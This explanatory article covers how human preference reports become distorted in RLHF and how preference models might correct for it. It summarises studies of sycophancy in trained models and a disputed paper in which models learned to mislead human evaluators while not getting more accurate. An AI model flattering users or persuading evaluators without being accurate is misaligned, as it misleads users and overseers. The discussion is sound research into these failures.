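# Distortion in Human Preference Reports and How Preference Models Correct for It

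## Reported preferences, underlying values and the Bradley-Terry model

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human choices. A person, called an *annotator*, reads two answers to the same question and records which one is better. This recorded choice is a *reported preference*. The developer collects many thousands of these and adjusts the system to produce more answers of the kind annotators picked. The method assumes that reported preferences follow the *underlying value* of the answers, which is how good the annotator would judge each answer to be, by their own standards, with full information and care.

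An annotator's reported preferences often roughly match their underlying values. The two differ when the annotator cares about factual accuracy but has no time to check the facts, picks the answer that looks more respectable, or works in a rating set-up that pushes the choice one way. Mismatches in all directions average out in a large dataset, but if they lean towards one kind of answer, a system trained on them will produce more of that kind. This lean is called a *distortion*. Researchers have proposed several ways to correct for it, most of which modify the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for pairwise choice.

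### How choices train a system

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps, following the recipe OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first take a language model that can only continue text and train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it responds to instructions. Next they collect comparisons from annotators and use them to train a *reward model*, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single score. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a number. In the last step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that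 score well. Because the score only approximates what people want, a penalty (the Kullback-Leibler or KL penalty) discourages the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

Best-of-N selection requires no further training. The system drafts N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparison pairs. DPO relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula for human choice, so faults in those choices also affect the system it trains.

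Preference training is now one of several training methods. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Preference data matter most for style and other qualities that people find hard to specify and programs can't check.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952, and statisticians have long used it to rate sports teams. Each competitor has a positive strength, and its probability of beating another is its share of their combined strength. A team of strength 3 beats a team of strength 1 in three matches out of four. For reward models it is handier to work with the logarithm of strength, which can be any number, positive or negative. With r for this score, the formula becomes

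P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The *logistic function* σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%, while a difference of −1 gives 27%. Because the probabilities depend only on differences, adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged, and a score of 4.2 means nothing on its own.

In the Bradley-Terry model, taking the *log-odds* of a choice converts its probability back into a score difference. If A wins 73% of comparisons, its odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so A's score is about 1 higher than its competitor's. Log-odds are convenient because separate influences on a choice can be added together and the total converted to a probability.

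Now take two answers to a question. Answer A is accurate and hedged, and answer B is confident and contains an error. By the annotators' own standards, with the facts checked, A is better by 1 unit. How often they choose A also depends on how closely their choices follow their values, and the *rationality parameter* β supplies this:

P(A over B) = σ(β[u(A) − u(B)]),

where u is the underlying value. At β = 1, A wins 73% of comparisons. At β = 2 it wins 88%, at β = 0.5 it wins 62%, and at β = 0 annotators might as well toss a coin. Choices alone cannot separate β from the unit in which values come (double every value, halve β, and nothing changes), so reward-model training ordinarily leaves β at 1.

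Developers fit the reward model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The training loss for one pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 when it is 2 points behind, so the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly have the most influence on its training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences.

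The same work treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex process and does not claim that human values are literally one number. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists these cycles among the known violations of the model. The single score also has to combine many influences. Slides from Lambert's course, RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, list helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the on-screen interface.

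### Where the formula comes from

In a sports league, the randomness comes from the match itself, but its source is less obvious when a person compares two texts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that earlier work on reward models had not explained this, and they set out three assumptions from which the Bradley-Terry formula follows.

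They assume, to begin with, that each answer has a fixed value. An annotator does not perceive this value exactly but perceives it plus an error, and picks whichever answer comes out higher. So A wins when

u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B), which is the same as e(B) − e(A) < u(A) − u(B).

The choice is random only because the errors vary from one annotator to the next. The remaining assumption is that the difference between the two errors follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal curve. A quantity with this distribution falls below a threshold t with probability σ(t). Setting t to the value difference gives the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1. In the example, A's value is 1 higher than B's, so B is chosen only when the errors favour B by more than 1, which happens in 27% of draws.

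The difference between two answers' errors follows a logistic distribution if each error is drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the largest of many random draws, with the same spread for every answer. A wider spread means a smaller β. If the errors are normally distributed instead, the result is a model Thurstone published in 1927. The two models are hard to tell apart in practice. Once the spreads match, a value difference of 1 gives the higher-valued answer a 71% chance of being preferred under Thurstone's model and 73% under Bradley and Terry's. Sun and colleagues attribute the logistic model's popularity to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

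So the shape of the curve matters much less than the requirement that the error difference come from the same distribution for every question and every pair of answers. The errors can be arbitrarily large, but they must not depend on whether an answer is long or short, confident or hedged.

Sun and colleagues calculate how often annotators pick the better of two answers when both come from the same system and the values of its answers are normally distributed. If β times the standard deviation of those values equals 1, annotators are right only 67.5% of the time. Doubling β raises this to about 78%. Roughly a third of the records in a dataset can therefore be wrong without any distortion, so a high error rate is poor evidence of distortion.

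Sun and colleagues also give a looser version, which drops the logistic curve and assumes only that the chance of a correct choice starts at 50% and rises with the gap in value. They argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, and that under this assumption a model that agrees closely enough with noisy annotators will mostly do so. The argument depends on the 50% minimum, so it does not cover annotators who are wrong more often than right on some kinds of pairs.

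### Errors with a direction

Suppose that annotators who cannot check facts tend to overrate answers that sound confident. They will not do it every time, but they do it on average, and the next batch of annotators does it too. The error now has two parts. One part, d, goes with features of the answer or of the rating situation. The rest behaves as Sun and colleagues require and still produces the logistic curve, which d shifts sideways:

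log-odds(A over B) = β[u(A) − u(B)] + [d(A) − d(B)].

This d is the distortion in log-odds. When both answers have the feature to the same degree, the two terms cancel and the choice reflects only value. The definition assumes that there is an underlying value to depart from, but an annotator may have no settled preference on some questions.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses nearly the same form. In its model, an annotator acts on a perceived reward, which is the true reward plus a personal bias for answers with some attribute, such as Markdown formatting, extra length, or a name that signals gender or ethnicity.

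In the example, suppose B's confidence adds an unwarranted 1.5 to its log-odds, so that d(A) − d(B) = −1.5. With β = 1, the log-odds for A fall from 1 to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the share of comparisons A wins falls from 73% to σ(−0.5) ≈ 38%. B now wins the other 62%, although all of these annotators would rate A higher after checking the facts.

How much damage the same distortion does depends on how far apart the answers are in value:

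| Value difference in A's favour (β = 1) | A wins, no distortion | A wins, distortion of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% |

The order reverses when the difference is below 1.5, and above that the better answer still wins, but by a smaller margin than it should. More reliable annotators would help if the distortion stayed the same size. At β = 2, the log-odds in the example become 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and A leads again with 62%. Unreliability alone cannot explain the reversal, because lowering β only reduces A's share from 73% towards 50%. The better answer's 38% share is below the minimum that Sun and colleagues assumed.

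Reward-model training treats the log-odds as differences in true value. Sun and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley-Terry assumptions, the scores converge on the true values (up to a constant) as comparisons accumulate. With distorted choices, the same procedure converges on βu + d instead. In the example, the reward model ends up scoring B half a point above A.

Optimising a system against a biased reward can amplify the effect of a small error such as this half-point lead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this process. With a KL penalty, the optimal system multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(λr) and then rescales, where r is the reward and λ sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. If a system starts out giving A and B equally often, then at λ = 4 a half-point lead multiplies B's odds by e², about 7.4, and the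 system gives B 88% of the time. Best-of-N selection depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the lead. With N = 4, the system returns B unless all four drafts are A, so it gives B 94% of the time. With an undistorted reward, it would have given A 94% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues' general condition is that optimisation raises the rate of an unwanted behaviour exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with e^(λr) among the original system's own answers. Training therefore has little to amplify in a system that almost never produces answers like B. In their analysis, optimisation can enlarge a bias in the reward but does not create one, so they trace the bias in preference training back to the annotators' choices.

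Ferrara and colleagues measured the size of the effect in an experiment. They signed each answer from a public dataset with a first name coded by gender and race, then simulated sixty annotators with planted biases towards certain names, averaging about 1 in log-odds. An annotator with a bias of 1 picks the favoured name in 73% of comparisons between equally good answers. After DPO training, a system that had used the names evenly chose the favoured kind with probability 0.96. The experiment shows that training can turn a moderate bias in the data into near-uniform behaviour, but it doesn't measure how biased real annotators are, because its annotators were simulated.

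### Random error and disagreement

When the worse answer wins a single comparison, the record doesn't show whether random error or distortion was responsible, but the two have different effects as comparisons accumulate. Without distortion, A's share of wins over B will typically land within four or five points of 73% after 100 comparisons, and within about half a point after 10,000. With the distortion, the share converges just as closely on 38%, so hiring more annotators makes the wrong result more certain.

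In the data used to train a reward model, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, so errors can't be averaged out over repeated comparisons of the same two answers. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous chatbots, which had gathered more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models. Because a reward model predicts scores from the text, it can instead average over different answers that share features. This works well for errors unrelated to the text. But a distortion tied to confidence recurs with every confident answer, and the reward model can't distinguish it from real merit.

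Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction for annotators who work under stress. If the effects of stress are independent and centred on a stable preference, they average out. If stress persistently shifts judgments in one direction, averaging does not remove the shift, even when the annotators don't influence one another. The paper presents a hypothesis without data, so it is not evidence that stress shifts judgments this way, but the statistical point does not depend on stress.

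The effect of an error also depends on which pair it falls on. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which concerns AI models that judge other models' answers, notes that reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood (the measure of how well the scores fit the data) by exactly the score gap between the two answers. This gap is almost zero for close pairs. Random flips on these pairs are expected under the Bradley-Terry model and average out, whereas errors on pairs that are far apart compress the scale of the scores and worsen the ranking. A distortion also reverses close pairs first, as the table shows, but these errors do not average out because they all favour the same feature.

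Some distortions are easy to reduce. If annotators added an undeserved 1.5 to the score of whichever answer came first on the screen, A would win 92% of comparisons when it came first and 38% when it came second. Showing the answers in random order would give A a 65% win rate, which is too low but correctly above 50%. Confidence has no equivalent fix, because it is part of the answer and stays the same in either position.

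Disagreement among annotators can produce the same pooled share as distortion. Suppose that 24% of annotators prize accuracy and value A one unit above B, while the other 76% want a direct reply and value B one unit above A, even knowing about the error. Both groups report faithfully, with β = 1. A then wins 38% of all comparisons, as it did under the distortion, so the pooled share is not enough to distinguish the two situations. Here, however, a "correction" in A's favour would override what most of the annotators want. Recovering the mix of annotators is itself hard. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices are not enough to recover it and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Distinguishing a distortion that all annotators share from a value that they all share is a further problem.

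In social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into a common decision, "distortion" has a different meaning. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define it as the worst-case ratio between the best average utility a system could achieve for its users and the average utility the trained system achieves. In their model, each user chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with no systematic error. The loss comes from fitting one reward model to people whose utilities differ, so a training method can have high distortion in this sense even when no individual report is systematically distorted.

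## Features that are hard to judge

In the running example, confidence added 1.5 to answer B's log-odds, although the annotators wanted accuracy. They used confidence as a *cue*, an easily seen feature that stands in for one they care about but cannot assess well. Two kinds of difficulty lead people to rely on cues. Annotators may be unable to detect the feature in the time they have, as with a wrong date in a paragraph of history. Or they may sense a quality, such as prose that reads well, but be unable to put it into words, and stop taking it into account when someone asks for their reasons. Psychologists studied versions of both difficulties long before chatbots were trained.

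### Knowing a number but not whether it is good

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. According to the essay collection Read the Sequences, students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the new-looking one and $20 for the torn one, while students who saw both offered $19 for the new-looking one and $27 for the torn one. Someone looking at a single dictionary can see that its cover is torn but can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

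Hsee calls the ease of judging an attribute its *evaluability*. An attribute is hard to evaluate when people know its value and which direction is better, but can't tell how good that value is. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment that changed evaluability directly, in which 202 students priced two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%) and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Some students knew only that lower distortion was better, while others also learned that distortion in most machines fell between 0.002% and 0.012%.

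| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | Price for the better sound | Price for the larger capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | One at a time | $212 | $256 |
| Also the usual range | Side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Also the usual range | One at a time | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, students who saw one player at a time based what they paid on capacity, which they understood. One extra sentence removed the reversal. In another experiment by the same group, 294 students rated a university applicant from 0 to 10 on the strength of an unfamiliar exam. Raising the score from 1,100 to 1,400 increased the average rating from 5.1 to 5.8 when students knew nothing about the exam, and from 3.0 to 8.3 when they knew the best and worst possible scores. They cared about the exam in both cases, but the score had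 little effect on the rating when they could not interpret it.

These effects have replicated fairly well. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one serving of ice cream valued 7 ounces in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one, but the order reversed when people saw both. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"*, report a mostly successful replication. A SIPS conference abstract, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), reports standardised effects of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 for three replicated experiments with 403 participants, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals.

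Hsee's findings about CD players may not fully apply to AI answers. Annotators usually see two answers side by side, which on Hsee's account should help them judge hard-to-evaluate features. It probably does help when the level of the feature is visible, such as the number of steps a set of instructions covers. A false date is harder to judge because annotators get no figure for accuracy, whereas Hsee's participants read the correct distortion figure in a description. If two answers disagree about the date, annotators at least have a reason for doubt, but if only one mentions it, the comparison doesn't help. Evaluability therefore explains how easily judged features crowd out others, but undetected errors need a further explanation. Hsee speculated that hard-to-evaluate attributes carry less weight because people are less certain about them, which may link the two.

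### Qualities that resist words

The classic source on the second difficulty is Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). In its first study, 49 students gave their preferences among strawberry jams, and some of them first analysed why they felt as they did. The jams had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45 in a *Consumer Reports* test with seven trained tasters, according to a protocol in JoVE, a journal of filmed laboratory methods. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with the tasters than the other students did.

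The second study had 243 students and used college courses instead of jam. Some students analysed their reasons for liking or disliking courses, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler argue that people who look for reasons attend to criteria that are poor guides to quality and then base their choices on them. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that attitudes shift when a reason against the original attitude happens to be salient or easy to recall.

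Asking annotators to justify a choice could therefore lead them to give less weight to how an answer reads and more to whatever is easiest to say about it, such as "it has more detail". This evidence is less direct than it looks, because Wilson and Schooler used expert opinion as their benchmark, while underlying value depends on the annotator's own standards. A student who likes the 32nd-ranked jam after some thought may simply like it, and Wilson and colleagues concede that the new attitudes might be seen as better informed and less impulsive. Their finding that introspection left people less satisfied with their choices is more relevant to distortion, since the standard there is people's own satisfaction.

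The two difficulties also need different remedies. More time and a search engine help annotators find errors they couldn't otherwise detect. They help little when annotators can perceive a quality but not describe it, and asking for more deliberation may even make those judgments worse.

### Why a careful annotator rewards confidence

An annotator who cares only about accuracy and makes the best possible use of the available information will still reward confidence whenever accuracy is hard to detect. Relying on such cues is therefore not necessarily a sign of laziness.

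Let b be an answer's accuracy and c its confidence, both measured in standard deviations from the average answer. Suppose that they are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, so that an answer one unit more confident than average is also, on average, 0.3 units more accurate. The annotator sees c exactly. Reading the answer gives only an impression of its accuracy,

s = b + noise,

where the noise has variance v and is unrelated to b and c. What is the best estimate of b?

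Start with confidence alone. It suggests an accuracy of 0.3c, and the variance left over is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The annotator now has two sources of information, the guess 0.3c with error variance 0.91 and the impression s with error variance v. The best combination weights each source by how precise it is, so the impression gets a share k = 0.91 / (0.91 + v) and the guess gets the rest:

best estimate of b = k·s + 0.3(1 − k)·c.

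| Noise variance v | Weight on the impression s | Weight on confidence c | Extra confidence that offsets one unit of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.3 |

When the noise variance is 0.25, the annotator's impression has a correlation of 0.89 with true accuracy, and confidence hardly affects the estimate. When the variance is 3, the correlation drops to 0.5, and a unit of confidence moves the estimate as much as a unit of accuracy. The annotator is right to use confidence as a cue, because ignoring it at this noise level would raise the mean squared error of the estimate from 0.70 to 0.75.

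Over many annotators, the noise in s averages out, leaving k·b + 0.3(1 − k)·c. The first term is the underlying value shrunk by a factor of k. The second is a distortion d, because it depends on a feature the annotator does not value. Noise therefore makes choices follow value less closely, as a lower β would, and also biases them towards confidence. A correction that only lowers β for difficult comparisons addresses the first effect but not the second.

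Suppose answer A is one unit more accurate than answer B but two units less confident. With β = 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, A wins about 65% of comparisons. With a variance of 3, A wins about 45%, so the worse answer wins more often even though all of these annotators reason correctly from what they can see.

Their estimates are right on average as long as confident answers tend to be more accurate, but training can undo that tendency. Suppose first that training only makes some of the system's existing answers more frequent, by the factor e^(λr) from the KL-penalised procedure. If b and c are jointly normal among those answers, their correlation stays at 0.3. At λ = 1, average confidence rises by 0.30 at both noise levels, but average accuracy rises by 0.80 with the clear impression and only 0.30 with the noisy one.

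However, a system can also learn a confident tone as a separate habit and apply it to everything. Tone then no longer indicates accuracy, so confidence should have no weight. A reward model trained on the old comparisons still gives it a weight of 0.23 at the higher noise level, so two extra units of confidence raise the reward by 0.46 without any gain in accuracy. Statistical controls for length and formatting aim to remove such terms afterward, but they can do so only if someone has identified the cue.

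The derivation is limited because real annotators don't calculate, and they may give a cue more or less weight than the formula does. They may also value confidence itself, because a direct answer is quicker to use. In that case, part of the weight on c belongs in u.

### How many errors annotators miss

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of language models' answers to see how this affected the errors annotators caught. Five models summarised news, described products and explained how to do things. One instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. Two others asked for childlike or technical language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 answers without seeing the instructions. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers carefully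 to estimate the true error rates. The rates below exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers reported factual errors at about a fifth of the authors' rate for ordinary answers, about an eleventh for assertive ones, and more than half for cautious ones. Complexity had no comparable effect on the number they reported. The written guidelines told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay (£0.60 a pair, at a median of over £13 an hour) implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair, which they had to check for a whole list of error types.

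By the authors' count, assertive answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. Cautious answers contained the fewest, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Here, a confident tone was a bad guide to accuracy. The hidden instructions changed the model's tone without changing its knowledge, and training can do the same.

The authors' rates deserve some caution. The authors knew their own hypothesis, and each of the five conditions had only about 60 of the 300 answers, so a rate of 20% has a standard error of about 5 points. The rates are too imprecise to rank the conditions with confidence, but they do show that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in ordinary answers.

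Hosking and colleagues also examined how errors relate to overall quality, since marking errors is a different task from choosing an answer. In an earlier round with 900 answers, one group marked ten types of error while another scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. A regression of the scores on the error marks gave the largest weight to refusals and much smaller weights to factual errors and misstatements of the user's own text. This probably understates how much people care about facts, because the regression used the crowd's own marks, and a badly measured variable gets too small a weight. Whether people overlook factual errors or don't care about them hardly matters for predicting what a reward model will learn, because an error that nobody notices can't lower a score.

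The same data show an effect similar to the jam effect but milder. When annotators marked errors before scoring an answer, their scores followed the listed errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. So the rating form changes how much weight raters give each feature. Whether this improves the scores depends on whether the list covers what matters.

In the second round, assertiveness correlated 0.68 with overall quality scores. It is unclear which causes which, since people may also perceive good answers as more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, seemed more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. Command had a different kind of preference training. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary, and the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to preference training.

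### Agreement with the user

A cue can also lie in the relation between the answer and the person who asked. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a system seeks approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's public helpfulness data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted

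P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where each φ is 1, 0 or −1 depending on which answer has more of the feature, and each α is the weight that human choices give it. This is a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of features that a reader can understand.

The fitted model predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though it did not always rank first, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

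A shift from 50% to 56% is 0.24 in log-odds, far below the 1.5 in the running example. The shift is an average over ordinary conversations, and in many of them the user has no mistaken belief to flatter. A regression also cannot show why annotators preferred agreeable answers. They may have taken agreement as a sign of accuracy or liked it for itself, or the agreeable answers may have been better in some way that the 23 labels missed.

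A separate test with known facts avoids part of this problem. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. For each, they prepared a truthful answer that explained the mistake and a sycophantic answer chosen for persuasiveness from 4,096 drafts. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less often as the misconceptions became harder to recognise as false. Flattery is an unlikely reason for preferring the false answer, because the crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else, but some may have shared the misconception.

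The noisy-impression model predicts this pattern, in which persuasive writing gets more weight as accuracy gets harder to see. The match is only qualitative, because difficulty was measured by how likely Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, rated each misconception to be true, which may differ from how hard people found it. The false answers were also the best of thousands of attempts to persuade, so this is a stress test and not an estimate of how often ordinary annotators go wrong.

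The reward model used to train Claude 2 had similar weaknesses. It preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. When it selected from 4,096 drafts for these misconceptions, about 75% of its selections were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a selector that always identified truthful answers correctly.

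Yet optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues tracked. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, and sycophancy was already present when that stage began. These results fit the condition that Shapira and colleagues later derived, because sycophantic answers do not necessarily earn the higher reward in every kind of task.

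The Hosking and Sharma experiments both measured how people judged mistakes made by models from 2023. Newer systems make fewer elementary errors, and their remaining errors may well be harder to spot, so the miss rates from these experiments can't simply be applied to them.

### A disputed demonstration

If annotators reward what convinces them, training on their choices could make systems more convincing without making them more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported this in two settings. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. After RLHF, the models persuaded human evaluators more often but performed the tasks no better. The paper presented this as a side effect of standard practice, in contrast to studies that deliberately use a flawed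 reward.

Other researchers who later tried to build on the code doubted that the practice was standard. In the story task, the training program cut each story off after 482 tokens (word fragments), although the model could take in 4,096. For most questions, the text that was left did not contain the answer. The reward model saw only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story, so it had no way to penalise a false argument. The model being trained could do little except guess and argue well. Consistent with this, the re-run models each chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

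The critics then repeated the story experiment with a general-purpose reward model, the full story, a newer model that could fit it, and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they restored the truncation but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing text therefore causes a large loss of accuracy, but the choice of model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning must also have contributed to the original result. The critics could do only a few runs, did not repeat the human evaluation, and re-tested only this one setting. For the programming task, they did not re-run the training but showed that about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit, which is a smaller flaw.

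Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They maintain that the effect was unintended but concede that the line between intended and unintended is debatable. Their defence is partly convincing for hard-to-judge features, because a rater who cannot check the source can only judge the argument. But it narrows the finding to what happens when neither the system nor its judge has the relevant information, and the experiment gives little indication of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute that this paper measures how large that incentive is.

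### Training on unreliable comparisons

Training on bad comparisons can produce misleading answers, or it can achieve nothing. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested this on school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely, where the right answers are known. Small language models stood in for fallible humans, writing the example answers for the first stage of training and making the comparisons for the second, which used DPO. The small models' mistakes resembled distortion more than random flips, because they came from failures of reasoning that recur on similar problems.

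In the first stage, larger models trained on the flawed examples outperformed the small models that had written them, though they fell well short of models trained on correct examples. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the system worse. When Ye and colleagues replaced the unreliable comparisons with perfect ones on the mathematics task, DPO worked, even though it started from the same flawed model.

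They trace the failure to the KL penalty. A weak penalty worked best when the comparisons were perfect, because the system could move far enough to unlearn the errors in its examples. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty let the system exploit the judge's mistakes, and only a strong one gave any improvement. But a strong penalty also keeps the system close to the errors it started with, so no single setting solves both problems.

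Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses the comparisons to revise the training examples instead. Two models each learn from half of the examples and write new answers for the other half. The unreliable judge compares each new answer with the existing one, and the winner stays in the dataset, with at most 15% of the examples changing per round. A fresh model then trains on the updated dataset. This method outperformed DPO in all four combinations of task and model that they simulated. Replacing examples without any comparison made performance worse, so the judge's comparisons still helped.

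Ye and colleagues also ran the procedure with people. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. Label refinement again performed best, and DPO with a weak penalty improved quickly and then stalled. But the results most resembled the simulation with unreliable examples and reliable comparisons, which suggests that the workers could still tell which of two everyday answers was better. The evidence that DPO collapses under bad comparisons therefore comes only from simulated judges. Ye and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

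Refinement improves the dataset only if the judge picks the better answer more than half the time, and distortion can prevent this. In the running example, annotators choose the accurate answer in 38% of comparisons, so refinement would replace accurate examples with confident ones, and each new model would learn from a worse dataset than the previous one did.

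## Social desirability and other effects of the rating situation

Annotators can know which answer they prefer and still record the other one. For example, an annotator may prefer a blunt reply about a bad business plan but mark the gentler reply as better because a supervisor will read the record. This differs from overlooking a factual error, where the annotator would choose the accurate answer if they could recognise it. More time to check facts would not change the choice of the gentler reply, but letting the annotator answer privately might.

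### Private and public answers

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give the answer that others would approve of. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition on Allen Edwards's 1953 study of the tendency in personality tests and Ivar Krumpal's 2013 review of surveys on sensitive topics. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) defines an undesirable answer as one that risks disapproval, for instance by making the respondent look prejudiced, selfish or unsympathetic.

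To measure the bias, researchers randomly assign people to answer either anonymously or in front of someone. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in what they privately think, so any difference between their answers must come from the setting. Researchers don't need to know anyone's true answer to use this method. But it underestimates the bias if people also distort their answers in private or don't trust the promise of anonymity.

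*Randomised response* deals with the lack of trust. Suppose a survey asks employees whether they have ever taken credit for a colleague's work. Each employee flips a coin and shows it to nobody. On heads they say yes whatever the truth is, and on tails they answer honestly. If 62% say yes and π is the true share, then

0.62 = 0.5 + 0.5π, so π = (0.62 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.24.

The true share is 24%. A yes reveals little about the person who gives it, because only 39% (0.24 / 0.62) of the people who say yes have done it. If 15% of a similar group admit it to an interviewer, the interview understates the share by 9 percentage points, or 0.58 in log-odds.

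The coin protects privacy but adds noise. With 1,000 respondents, the estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 1.4 for honest answers to a direct question, and matching the direct question's precision would take about five times as many people. Respondents must also follow the coin toss. If one in ten of those who should say yes are unwilling to, the yes share drops to 56% and the estimate to 12%, half the true figure. Because the method estimates only the group's share, it can measure a bias but can't correct individual records.

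### From surveys to comparisons of AI answers

Suppose annotators value a blunt answer 0.5 above a polite one. With β = 1, they choose the blunt answer in 62% of private comparisons. If an audience adds 1 to the polite answer's log-odds, the blunt answer's share falls to 38%. This effect depends on both the answer and the setting, because the polite answer gains only when there is an audience. Randomly assigning annotators to compare the same pair in private or in public would therefore reveal the distortion. The log-odds for the blunt answer would be 0.5 in private and −0.5 in public, and the difference of 1 is the size of the distortion.

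The same thing could happen when an annotator laughs at a crude joke but rates the tame one higher, or wants a straight answer to a question about drugs but rates the refusal higher.

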